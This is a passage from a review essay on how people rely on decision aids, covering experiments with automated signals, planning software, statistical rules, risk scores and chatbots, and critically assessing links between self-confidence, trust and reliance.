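Students may not have given the worse aid too much weight. Wiczorek and Meyer measured how far each signal shifted students' readiness to reject a product, in the same units as d′. By the signal-detection benchmark, the ideal shift is about 1.2 for the better aid and 0.5 for the worse one. Students with the better aid and feedback came close to the ideal, shifting by 1.1 after red signals and 1.2 after green ones. Without feedback they shifted by only 0.8 and 0.6. Students with the worse aid shifted by between 0.2 and 0.6, which is about right on average. Their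 own judgement of the bars may have deteriorated instead. Everyone did the unaided trials first, and the aided block was more than three times as long, so students may have become tired. They may also have looked less carefully once they had a signal to go by.

The confidence-versus-trust rule predicted reliance poorly. Before the aided trials, students rated their self-confidence at 3.5 and their trust in the better aid at 3.4, although that aid was much more accurate than they were. Those who had trained with the worse aid rated their trust in it at only 2.5. According to the rule, they should have ignored it, but its signals still affected their decisions. Self-confidence was unrelated to reliance, and trust was related only to how far students followed green signals (a correlation of 0.31) and to how accurate their decisions were (0.32). These correlations combine both aids, so they may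 partly reflect that the better aid produced both more trust and better decisions.

Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat an aid as a teammate, feeling that they should contribute something and that the aid should have some say, however good or bad either of them is. Earlier research on human advice found something similar. Experts accepted about 20% of novices' advice, while novices accepted no more than 40% of the advice they were offered. The teammate idea is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Researchers could test it by telling some participants that the decision is theirs alone and others that their job is to check the aid.

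Feedback raised students' confidence, although Wiczorek and Meyer had thought it might curb it. The increase was reasonable for students with the better aid, because their decisions had improved. Students with the worse aid made poorer decisions than they had alone, yet their confidence did not fall significantly. Their confidence would have diverged from their accuracy if it truly held steady, but with only 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a fall.

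### How far people fall short

Bartlett and McCarley measured how far people's accuracy with an aid fell short of several benchmarks. They ran three experiments and analysed data from 36 people in each. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, in a mix of about 52 to 48. They knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, and they received feedback after every decision. They were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid. They would have been right 93% of the time if they had always followed the aid, and about 95% if they had made the best use of its answers.

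In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed the strength of its evidence, as in "Orange 2.14". Participants could have reached about 96% accuracy by using these numbers ideally, but they did no better than participants in the experiment without them. Awarding points for correct answers also made no clear difference.

Two explanations fit the results equally well. Participants may have leaned towards the aid's answer only about half as far as they should have, or they may have deferred to the aid in a random share of disagreements. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the first explanation, because the second works only if people's rates of deferring are spread evenly from never to always, with no typical rate. The two explanations make different predictions about confidence. Someone who leans too little towards the aid will still overrule it mainly when their own evidence is strong, while someone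 who defers at random will overrule it as often when they are unsure as when they are confident.

If people adjust too little to the quality of an aid, they should waste more of the benefit of a good aid than of a mediocre one. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested this prediction on 127 people by varying the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. Decisions fell short of the ideal in every condition, and the shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

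Suppose someone settles every disagreement with the aid by coin flip, so that their final accuracy is halfway between their unaided accuracy and the aid's. If they are 70% accurate unaided and the aid is 80% accurate, they get 75%, 5 points less than if they had always followed the aid. With a 90% accurate aid, they lose 10 points. If the task also becomes harder for them and their unaided accuracy drops to 60% while the aid's stays at 90%, they lose 15.

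People can therefore gain more from an aid on hard cases and still waste more of its help there. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 36 students sorted shapes with aids that were right 82% or 50% of the time, and the benefits were clear on the difficult shapes. When the researchers mixed the aids at random, reliability affected performance less, probably because students found it harder to learn which aid deserved attention.

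### Overruling an aid that people believe is better

People sometimes ignore good advice even when they underrate themselves, so overconfidence can't be the only explanation. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) asked 160 people whether pairs of unfamiliar faces showed the same person. Participants judged 40 pairs alone and another 40 with the answers of a simulated face-recognition system. They knew the system was 95% accurate but received no feedback on their decisions. With the system's answers, their average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%, still below the system's own.

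After the unaided pairs, participants estimated that they had got 64% right, 18 points below their actual score. They estimated the system's accuracy at 88%. Given those beliefs, they should have accepted almost all of its advice. They seem to have expected not to, since they predicted an average score of 81.5% with its help, and 79% of them predicted a score below 95%.

Lee and Moray's difference score had a correlation of 0.32 with how much participants gained from the system, compared with 0.18 for trust alone and −0.17 for self-confidence alone. The confidence-versus-trust rule therefore has some value for predicting who will use an aid more. But it poorly describes what people do in each case, because the average participant trusted the system more than themselves and still overruled it.

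The correlation is also weak evidence of good judgement, because the system was more accurate than almost everyone, so almost anyone inclined to defer to it would improve. Participants saw two wrong answers from the system. The 130 who said they trusted it corrected 1.06 of them on average, and the 30 who did not corrected 1.33. Without the system's answer, both groups got about 1.6 of two such pairs right.

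Fifteen participants beat the system by getting all 40 aided pairs right, and another 22 did so by missing only one. They had been fairly accurate alone, at about 86%, but so had the participants who exactly matched the system's 95%. Because the system made only two errors for participants to catch, luck probably explains some of the perfect scores.

Self-confidence was unrelated to accuracy in this experiment, and it rose slightly after people had used the system. Their estimate of how well they would do alone also rose, from 64% to 69%. They may have been taking credit for the system's help, or they may have judged themselves too harshly when they started the task and then corrected for it, since they had estimated 72% before seeing any faces. No comparison group did the second half without the system, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

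### When people come close to the limit

In one experiment, people used an aid almost as well as they could have. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, asked 132 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "clock". For three quarters of the 256 images, participants could see an aid's answer from the start, on a grid where darker green meant a higher probability. A third of the participants had an aid that was less accurate than people, a third had one about as accurate, and a third had one more accurate. All three groups improved, including the group with the least accurate aid.

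Tejeda Lemus and colleagues compared these results with a theoretical limit, which they calculated by counting an image as correct if either the person or the aid identified it. To reach this limit, a participant would have to choose the correct answer in every disagreement where either they or the aid was right. Participants came close to it with all three aids.

Participants could exceed this limit because the grid could show several candidates, and they might spot the right answer even when it was neither the aid's first choice nor their own. The 16 options probably also made disagreements easier to settle. Someone who can't make out an image may see the bear as soon as the aid suggests one, and if the aid suggests a clock, may see just as quickly that there isn't one. People can't check a suggestion of "orange" this way when they look at a field of blue and orange dots.

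Tejeda Lemus and colleagues offer three explanations: people are experts at recognising everyday objects and know how well they can do it; stating their confidence made them reflect on each answer; and feedback taught them how good the aid was. Feedback alone cannot be enough, because Bartlett and McCarley's participants also had it after every trial. The effect of stating confidence remains unknown, because everyone in the noisy-image experiment rated every answer, leaving no group without ratings for comparison. Other experiments occasionally asked people to rate their general self-confidence, but this doesn't require them to think about a particular answer.

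People can use an aid selectively even when the images are unfamiliar. In *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022), students judged mammograms or the direction of moving dots with an aid they knew was 70% accurate. The typical participant was right about 95% of the time on the easier items and about 52% of the time on the harder ones. Participants ignored the aid on the easier items and relied on it for the harder ones.

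In both experiments people could see which cases were hard. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues used eight levels of distortion, and Liang and colleagues used two very different levels of difficulty. Bartlett and McCarley gave every image the same underlying mix of colours, so their participants had little basis for deciding when to defer. Familiarity may therefore help mainly because people notice when they fail to recognise something familiar. Researchers could test this by giving people equally familiar images that either vary visibly in difficulty or all look equally hard.

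### When the aid gets better or worse

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues tested how changes in an aid's accuracy affect trust and self-confidence. Participants judged 300 blue-and-orange images without feedback, while the aid's accuracy either rose in steps from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. They rated their trust and self-confidence after every ten images. Trust fell as the aid got worse, but it also fell in the group whose aid was improving. Self-confidence changed during the session, with no significant difference between the groups. If people judged themselves by the results they achieve with an aid, self-confidence should have risen in the group whose aid improved and fallen in the other.

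Another group started with a 70% accurate aid, which became perfect by the fourth of six blocks. Their trust and self-confidence both rose. Their accuracy stayed between 80% and 85%, even though copying the aid would have given them 100% in the last three blocks. Their self-confidence and accuracy therefore diverged, but the cause is uncertain. Participants rated the statement "I am confident in my abilities to perform this task", which could refer to their own skill or to their performance with the aid. Practice alone might also have made them more confident.

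Rittenberg and colleagues also found that trust followed the aid's accuracy more closely when people were more self-confident. They suggest that confident people feel better able to judge an aid. If so, self-confidence is not always an obstacle to using an aid well.

Trust and self-confidence changed less in two follow-up experiments. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked 80 people to answer before and after receiving the aid's advice. Neither trust nor self-confidence changed significantly as the aid improved or deteriorated, although the accuracy of people's final answers rose and fell with the aid's. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave another 80 people feedback after every trial and found much the same result.

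Holland and Neyedli interpret this as a sign of complacency, but people who pay a constant amount of attention to an aid would produce the same pattern. Someone who adopts the aid's answer in half of all disagreements becomes more accurate whenever the aid does, even without noticing that the aid has improved. The first follow-up provides a little evidence that people do notice. Participants became slightly more willing to switch to an improving aid and slightly less willing to switch to a deteriorating one. The difference between the groups was significant, but neither trend was significant by itself.

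However, self-confidence can respond to an aid's errors. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 70 people searched sonar images for mines with an aid that was always 83% accurate overall. The aid gave false alarms on 12% of the mine-free images in one block and on 24% in another, where it missed fewer mines. In the 24% block, people's confidence and sensitivity (d′) were both lower than in a later block without the aid. Telling participants about the false-alarm rate increased their trust in the aid but did not affect their self-confidence.

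### Artificial tasks and novice participants

An aid with programmed errors may fail differently from a real one. The face-recognition network behind the simulated system made only two errors on the 80 face pairs, so Carragher and colleagues added two more. Their earlier work found that people and the system tend to make mistakes on the same faces. Experiments that place an aid's errors at random therefore make them easier for people to correct than a real system's errors would be. The best face-recognition systems are more than 99.9% accurate on standard sets of good photographs. An operator might use one for days without seeing an error, and an hour-long experiment can't show whether they would still be checking for errors by then.

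The balance of cases is also unusual. Half of the products in Wiczorek and Meyer's factory were faulty, and half of the sonar images contained a mine. When real faults are rare, most alarms from even a good aid are false, and operators may learn to ignore it. An evenly balanced task cannot show how quickly that happens.

Most participants were students or online workers who had never done the task before. Wiczorek and Meyer argue that trained operators probably have the same basic tendencies, but they did not test any. Experience could change the results in either direction. Some forensic face examiners are exceptionally accurate and might catch more of an aid's errors, while people who use a reliable system every day might come to trust it too much.

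People judging coloured dots also have no information beyond the image that the aid uses. In other settings, a doctor may know something about a patient that an aid does not, and a chatbot can give reasons that its user finds convincing. Participants in these experiments had little to lose beyond points or a small bonus, so how readily they overruled an aid is weak evidence of what they would do if they had to answer for the consequences.

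## Experiments with planning software, statistical rules and risk scores

Participants judging a field of coloured dots can see almost everything they need to find the correct answer. Managers, lenders and lawyers often have to make forecasts from a few clues, and even the best method is wrong much of the time. In experiments with this kind of forecasting, some people became confident because of software that did not help them, while others trusted their own judgement so much that they barely used a better method.

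### Planning software and the illusion of control

Business planners have long used spreadsheets for "what-if" analysis. They type in a possible decision, such as how much to produce next month, and the program calculates the predicted result. Then they change the numbers and try again. The software doesn't recommend decisions, so it can help only planners who think of a good one to try.

Kottemann, Davis and Remus (1994), in *Computer-Assisted Decision Making*, compared people who used this software in a simulated production-planning task with people who planned without it. According to Mathiyalakan (2008), in *An Examination of Decision Confidence and Illusion of Control*, those with the software were highly confident but performed significantly worse. A later paper by two of the original researchers and their colleagues gives a milder summary of this experiment and a similar one. *Overconfidence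 in What-if Analysis* (Davis, Kotteman and colleagues, 1996) reports that the software had no significant effect on the quality of decisions, but people thought it significantly more effective than planning unaided. The two accounts differ on whether the software did harm, but neither reports any benefit. People also took significantly longer when they used it.

An earlier experiment with a production-scheduling task, *What-if analysis and the illusion of control*, found that about half the participants did better with the software and the rest did worse. All but one believed that it had helped them, and those who had done worse with it still believed this after feedback showed otherwise. Chance alone would produce an even split if the software made no difference, since anyone's results vary from one attempt to the next, but it doesn't explain why nearly everyone believed the software had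 helped.

Misplaced confidence in a method matters most when a better one is available. Davis and Kottemann also offered people a simple decision rule that would have cut their costs significantly, but people rated it no more effective than what-if analysis. In another of their experiments, feedback on performance improved people's opinion of the rule, their use of it and their results. Mathiyalakan reports that a written description of the rule's benefits improved neither their opinion nor their results.

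The psychologist Ellen Langer used the term "illusion of control" in 1975 for an expectation of success higher than the real odds justify. She argued that it arises when a situation governed partly by chance has features of a skilled task, such as active involvement. Davis and colleagues suggested that typing in one plan after another might have this effect, or that seeing many predicted results, some of them good, might make success easier to imagine and so seem more likely. They designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. Every participant would see ten plans. Half would type the plans in and half would not, and half of each group would see the predicted results. If typing alone raised confidence, involvement would be the cause. They published this design before running the experiment.

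Other evidence on the illusion of control is mixed. In *Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control*, people who expected more success with decision software were more satisfied and less inclined to think further before deciding, but their expectations were unrelated to how well they did. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, in which having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it improved their chances. Those experiments tested choice rather than the use of planning software, so they weaken the general theory more than the findings about software.

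The software findings don't always hold either. *The effect of decision support systems on managerial performance and decision confidence* had people manage a company's liquid assets for 24 periods, and half of the participants could use a what-if tool. The two groups generally did not differ significantly in performance or confidence, although the top and bottom quarters of performers in the what-if group were more confident than the same quarters of the other group. Marsden and Mathiyalakan had people play loan officers who earned money for good decisions and paid to use the system. The what-if tool again gave no advantage, but this time people judged its value accurately. Mathiyalakan attributes such accuracy to the payments. That may be right, but the task was also different.

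### A good rule left unused

The opposite mistake is common outside the laboratory. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) describes a formula for recognising heart disease that doctors in one emergency room had to use during a research project. When the formula became optional, they used it for 2.8% of patients. In another study, only 2 of 91 auditors consistently used a formula for rating bonds.

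Overconfidence is only one possible reason professionals ignore formulas. They may feel that handing a decision to a formula neglects their duty or treats people as numbers. A doctor who knows that a formula is more accurate on average still can't tell whether it is right about a particular patient. If these are the real reasons, correcting professionals' overconfidence won't make them use the formula, because they will find another justification for ignoring it.

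Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, studied this using baseball and a simple rule rather than a computer. According to Sieck and Arkes, participants first took a quiz on the rules of the game. Then, for each of 19 years, they tried to pick which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award, based on each player's batting average, home runs, runs batted in and team position. The researchers told them that always choosing the player whose team had finished highest would be right about 75% of the time.

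People who did well on the quiz were more confident than those who did badly, but they relied less on this rule and picked significantly fewer winners. This differs from the Dunning-Kruger pattern because the overconfident people did know more about baseball. Their knowledge didn't help them much in guessing who had won an award, and it gave them a reason to depart from the more useful rule.

This was still a correlation, because nobody had experimentally changed the participants' confidence. People who know a sport may want to use their knowledge however well they expect to do. The same problem affects a 1996 study by Whitecotton, in which financial analysts who were more confident before a forecasting task relied less on an aid during it.

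### Trying to reduce overconfidence

Sieck and Arkes therefore tried to lower people's overconfidence and see whether they then used an aid more. Participants played a new lawyer whose boss was testing how well they could predict jurors' opinions. They saw five facts about each juror: age, political party, whether the juror drank alcohol, how often the juror attended religious services, and the juror's views on premarital sex. Participants then predicted whether the juror believed that terminally ill people should be allowed to end their own lives, and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. The "jurors" were real people who had answered a 1993 survey.

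Participants could click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction and the probability that it was right. The researchers told them that the equation had been right on 77% of the cases used to build it and might do slightly worse on new ones. It was right on 74% of new cases.

In the first experiment, with 114 students, students without the equation were right about 61% of the time and students with it 65%. Average confidence was about 76% in every group. Participants could have reached 70% by ignoring the equation and going only by each juror's view of premarital sex.

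Afterwards, participants who had the equation were reminded that whenever they disagreed with it, either they or the equation had to be wrong. They then estimated how often they had been right in these cases. Those who had received no feedback during training said 61%, and those who had received it said 49%. The true figure was about 25% in both groups. Participants disagreed with the equation on a fifth of the jurors, so they were right and it was wrong on about 5% of all jurors, while they were wrong and it was right on about 15%. Their accuracy was therefore about ten percentage points lower than the equation's. But they had looked at the equation's answer for fewer than half of the jurors, so they must often have been guessing whether they had disagreed with it.

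They were also right less often when they disagreed with the equation than they would have been if their errors were independent of its errors. With independent errors, a person who is right 62% of the time should be right in 36% of disagreements with an equation that is right 74% of the time. These participants used the same five facts as the equation, so they tended to make the same mistakes. When they departed from it, they usually had no extra information to justify it.

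Sieck and Arkes tried several kinds of feedback in a training round and measured the results of each in a later round without feedback. The figures below are for participants who had access to the equation in that later round.

| Experiment and training | Looked at the equation | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no feedback | 43% | 77% | 65% | 12 |
| 1: told the right answer each time | 30% | 76% | 65% | 11 |
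| 2: told the right answer each time | 29% | 74% | 67% | 7 |
| 2: same, plus questions about disagreements | 39% | 75% | 67% | 8 |
| 2: same, plus a graph of confidence and accuracy | 26% | 73% | 67% | 6 |
| 2: same, plus both | 48% | 74% | 68% | 6 |
| 3: no feedback | 48% | 74% | 64% | 10 |
| 3: graph, plus questions answered from memory | 68% | 74% | 68% | 6 |

Telling people the right answer after each of 120 jurors did not reduce their overconfidence, partly because single outcomes are weak evidence in a task like this. Over 20 jurors, someone who is right 65% of the time would average 13 correct answers and the equation would average about 15, but luck typically moves either score by about 2. A person can therefore easily outscore the equation by chance and conclude that they don't need it.

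In the second experiment, 148 students and employees each received $10, to rule out the possibility that the first group hadn't cared. After every 40 jurors, some participants had to say whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. Others saw a bar graph of their average confidence beside their percentage correct. Neither method reduced overconfidence. The questions led people to look at the equation more often in the later round, perhaps because answering them had made it familiar. Use of an aid can therefore rise for reasons other than lower self-confidence.

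In the third experiment, 75 students judged 60 jurors without the equation or any feedback. Half of them then saw the graph and had to enter, from memory, their average confidence, their percentage correct, and how far and in which direction they should adjust their confidence. They couldn't continue until their entries were correct. In the next round, when the equation became available, these students looked at it for 68% of jurors, compared with 48% in the other group. Their judgments also agreed with it more often (87% against 78%) and were right more often.

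Average confidence was 74% in both groups, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed because accuracy rose. Sieck and Arkes had anticipated this possibility. In a separate check without the equation, the same feedback lowered confidence from 74.6% to 71.1% and left accuracy about the same. When the equation was available, its probabilities, which averaged about 75%, probably pulled people's ratings back up. However, nobody tested this by measuring the students' confidence after the feedback but before they saw the equation. The experiment shows that people consult an aid more when they are made to study their own record, but it gives less direct evidence that lower self-confidence was the reason.

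Even the students who had studied their record fell short of the equation's 74%. They still thought they had been right in 54% of the cases where they disagreed with it, an overestimate of 34 percentage points. Sieck and Arkes concluded that it might be more practical to raise people's confidence in an equation than to lower their confidence in themselves. Attitudes to statistics may also matter. In the first experiment, people who liked statistics looked at the equation more often (a correlation of 0.54), but the relationship was weaker in the second experiment and not significant in the third.

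### Risk scores and AI advice

The students in these experiments knew roughly how accurate the equation was. Ben Green and Yiling Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), examined whether people could judge an algorithm's accuracy for themselves. Online participants made predictions about criminal defendants awaiting trial or people applying for loans, using an algorithm's risk score. Green and Chen varied how participants saw and used the score. Participants could not effectively judge the accuracy of their own predictions or the algorithm's in any version, and they did not adjust their reliance to how well the algorithm performed. The confidence-versus-trust rule is of little use to people in this position because both beliefs it compares are unreliable.

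He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, asked whether people who overestimate themselves use AI advice too little. With an AI system's help, 249 participants answered multiple-choice logic questions about a short text. Those who overestimated their performance relied on the system significantly less than the others and rejected good advice too often. But assessing themselves accurately did not guarantee that people relied on the system well. People who underestimated themselves used the advice better and scored higher.

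The direction of causation is uncertain. Suppose two people each expect to get four questions out of six right. One accepts good advice and gets four, and the other rejects it and gets two. The second person counts as an overestimator because they rejected the advice. When people estimate their score on questions they answered with an aid, poor reliance and overestimation will therefore tend to occur together even if self-confidence does not affect reliance.

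He and colleagues also tested a tutorial. It told participants the correct answers and, where they had chosen wrongly, explained both why the right answer was right and why theirs was wrong. This was meant to show people their real level and make them better at the task. It made self-assessments much more accurate, but the overall gains in reliance and performance were not statistically significant. Two opposite effects lay behind that result:

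- People who had overestimated themselves went on to rely on the AI more appropriately, which their improved self-assessment partly explained.
- People who had underestimated themselves also came to judge themselves more accurately, but their reliance and their performance became significantly worse.

He and colleagues suggest that the second group learned they were better than they had thought and wrongly concluded that they were better than the AI. Their low opinion of themselves was mistaken, but it had led them to take good advice. As in the ideal-decision-maker calculations, underrating oneself does no harm when the aid is the better judge. Correcting the error then can't improve decisions, and it makes them worse if people come to overrate themselves or underrate the aid.

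Regression to the mean could also explain some of this pattern. Even without a tutorial, people who looked like overestimators after an unlucky first round would tend to do better on the next set of questions, and people who looked like underestimators after a lucky one would tend to do worse. Testing the suggestion about feeling superior to the AI also requires measuring how accurate people think the AI is. Participants' general trust in the system did not change after the tutorial, which is weak evidence against that suggestion.

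He and colleagues expected that showing people the pieces of logic behind the AI's answer would let them see when to accept it, but these explanations improved neither their self-assessment nor their reliance on the AI.

### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

More recently, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured beliefs about the AI directly in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. In their study, 240 people made 7,200 decisions while using what they believed was a single AI system for three tasks: checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. The researchers scripted its answers so that its accuracy was constant within each task but differed between tasks. For each decision, participants either accepted the AI's output or acted on their own.

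Within a task, people revised their beliefs about the AI in the right direction, but at only about half the rate that probability theory prescribes. For example, suppose a user believes an AI is right 80% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it get eight out of ten answers right. Then it gets only four of the next ten right. Counting all twenty answers, the user should now believe the AI is right 60% of the time, but someone who updates at half the proper rate would still believe 70%. If they are right 65% of the time themselves, they should stop following the AI, but it would still seem more accurate to them than their own judgment. Slow updating also makes people reluctant to use an aid that is better than they first thought.

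Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Those who rated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. A system that checks grammar badly may be badly made in general, so its record on one task is some evidence about another. Biswas and colleagues' claim that rational users would start afresh therefore seems too strict. How much weight the evidence deserves depends on how strongly a system's abilities are correlated, which users rarely know. Part of the association may also come from stable differences between people. Those with a greater general tendency to trust automation began with higher expectations and would probably give higher ratings throughout.

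People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy predicted acceptance of its output better than their self-confidence did. The paper is inconsistent about whether self-confidence had a separate effect. Its abstract reports that more self-confident people relied on the AI less when their beliefs about it were the same, but its introduction reports no such effect. Either way, the results suggest that trying to improve reliance by correcting only people's view of themselves, as the 2023 tutorial mainly did, may leave the more important belief uncorrected.

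Longer experience with feedback brings people closer to an aid. *The Confidence Equation*, from the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six studies in which people rated companies' credit over three sessions. They gave a first estimate, saw an AI's estimate and then decided whether to adjust their own. With practice, their first estimates moved towards the AI's and became more accurate. People who adjusted further towards the AI's estimate made smaller errors, but most still settled between the two figures, closer to their own. They did much the same when the adviser was human, and replications with full-time employees gave broadly similar results.

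In some of the studies, participants also saw the company's credit score from the previous year. They were much more likely to follow the AI when its estimate was close to this score, and relied on their own judgement when the two conflicted. Agreement is weak evidence that an estimate is right if the errors overlap, for instance because the AI bases its estimate largely on last year's score. Practice can create the same problem, because when people's first estimates come to resemble the AI's, they learn less from agreeing with it, even as their own accuracy improves.

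## Experiments with chatbots

Chatbots answer almost any question in fluent prose, including questions on which the user has no opinion to compare with the answer. Before chatbots existed, psychologists found that people who look up an answer with a search engine sometimes come away believing that they knew it.

### Searching the internet

*Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) reported nine experiments on this mistake. People who had searched online for explanations rated their own knowledge more highly, even when the researchers controlled for how long people spent and what they read. The effect extended to questions unrelated to the searches. According to the blog Information Literacy (2015), it appeared even when the searches found nothing. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated the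 main result in four experiments. People who searched for explanations were more confident in their ability to explain things than people who only read the same explanations.

Ward (2021) ran eight experiments with 1,917 people for *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*. In the first, according to the British Psychological Society, participants answered ten general-knowledge questions either alone or with Google, then rated statements such as "I have a better memory than most people". Ward concluded that using Google inflates people's confidence in their own memory and makes them overestimate how much they will know without the internet.

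A review of research on doctors' self-assessment, *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, lists six studies that support this kind of effect and one that failed to replicate it. It also notes that the mistake may do little harm if doctors will have the same reference tools at work. However, the search experiments concerned knowledge without the internet, while most chatbot experiments concern performance with the chatbot.

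### Overestimating a score

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic questions from the American law-school admission test, with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o, a 2024 model) on the same screen. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message per question, and could use a button to copy the question into the chat. After each answer they rated their confidence on a slider from "unsure" to "certain". At the end they estimated how many questions they had got right using the AI.

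Participants using ChatGPT answered 12.98 questions correctly on average but estimated 16.50. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 over 100 attempts, and people who took the same test unaided in a study by Jansen and colleagues averaged 9.45. ChatGPT therefore seems to have helped participants, though they still overestimated their scores by about 3.5 points on average. Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, presents the AI as the cause of this overestimation.

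Study 2 included a control group that took the test without AI. The researchers offered both groups a bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

| | Without AI (207 people) | With AI (245 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right, out of 20 | 9.71 | 13.31 |
| Estimated number right | 13.62 | 17.13 |
| Overestimate | 3.91 | 3.82 |
| Discrimination (area under the curve) | 0.61 | 0.62 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores by 3.6 questions and their estimates of those scores by 3.5. People overestimated their scores by almost four questions both with and without it, so the results don't support the headline's causal claim. The ratings of individual answers are consistent with this. They averaged about 10 points higher with ChatGPT (85 out of 100, compared with 75), while accuracy was 18 points higher.

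Study 1 suggested that AI increased overestimation, but only because it compared the AI group with the earlier sample. A statistical model put the general tendency to overestimate at 0.45 in the AI group and 0.23 in that sample. In Study 2, the same model gave 0.63 with AI and 0.75 without, which is no clear difference. Study 2 offers the better comparison because Fernandes and colleagues recruited its control group for the same study and offered the same bonus. However, they dropped 43 of the 250 people in the control group but only 5 of the 250 in the AI group, mostly for finishing too quickly, so the two groups may differ in how seriously they took the test.

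Discrimination was poor in both groups, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. It usually improves with accuracy, but here it was hardly better in the more accurate group, which may count slightly against the AI.

The size of the overestimate also depends on the model. GPT-4o got about two thirds of the questions right. If participants had used a model that got 19 out of 20 and still estimated 17, they would have underestimated their scores.

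### AI literacy and the missing Dunning-Kruger effect

Two other claims from this research have spread widely. One is that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", as Robin Welsch, who worked on the research, put it. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their technical understanding of AI, ability to appraise it critically and practical use of it. Those who claimed more technical understanding tended to overestimate their scores more, with correlations of 0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 in Study 2. A correlation of that size accounts for about 4% of the differences between people in how much they overestimated. For the other two parts of the questionnaire, the correlations were between 0.05 and 0.14.

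The questionnaire is self-reported, so people who tend to rate themselves highly will probably claim both to understand AI and to have scored well, whether or not they have ever used a chatbot. Comparing the correlation with and without AI would help show whether this tendency explains it, but Fernandes and colleagues didn't give the control group the questionnaire. They warn that the correlations are small and that self-reported literacy may not reflect real skill.

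The simple averages contradict the second claim, that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappears when people use AI. In Study 1, the lowest-scoring group got 10.8 questions right and estimated 15.3, while the highest-scoring group got 16 and estimated 17.7. The lowest-scoring group thus overestimated by about three questions more than the highest. The pattern was similar in Study 2.

The claim rests on the statistical model, which treats a person's estimate as a combination of skill, a bias that everyone shares, and "noise". When the noise value is 1, estimates follow skill closely. At higher values, everyone's estimate moves towards the middle of the scale, so weak performers guess too high and strong ones may guess too low. In Study 1, the value was 1.78 for the earlier sample without AI and 1.01 for the people with ChatGPT. In Study 2, it was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it. Under the Study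 1 values, someone who gets 30% right without AI would estimate 43%, and someone who gets 80% right would estimate 73%. With AI, people with the same scores would estimate 47% and 90%, so even the strong performer would overestimate.

In the AI group, "skill" means a person's score with ChatGPT's help. Everyone had the same aid, and more than half of the participants scored 14, 15 or 16, with 16 the highest score in Study 1. Someone who reasons badly but copies ChatGPT's answers would look about as skilled as everyone else. To find out whether poor reasoners judge their own performance least accurately when they use AI, Fernandes and colleagues would have needed to measure how well the same people reason without it. They accept that the AI may have made participants "equally skilled yet unaware of their performance".

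Copying could also explain why 55% of participants scored above ChatGPT's average of 13.65. Fernandes and colleagues treat this as a sign that some people improved on the AI, but ChatGPT's answers vary between attempts, so people who only copied them would also beat its average about half the time. When asked how they had used ChatGPT, 59% of participants described relying on it heavily, and 22% said they had used it to check answers they had worked out themselves.

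### Following a chatbot that is wrong

The researchers did not control when ChatGPT made mistakes in that research, so hard questions and bad advice tended to come together. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, separated the two by controlling when the chatbot was wrong. They used seven questions of a kind that has an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

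The chatbot, again GPT-4o, had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to others. Each answer came with a short explanation, which can make an answer more convincing. Participants could consult the chatbot or ignore it, and they typed their own final answers.

In Study 1, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot, which they did on just over half of the questions. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, including questions on which they didn't consult it. When they did consult it, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

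Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They contrast it with "cognitive offloading", in which a person hands part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking about the problem. To measure surrender, they counted how often people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it. Across their three studies, people did so in 73.2% of those cases.

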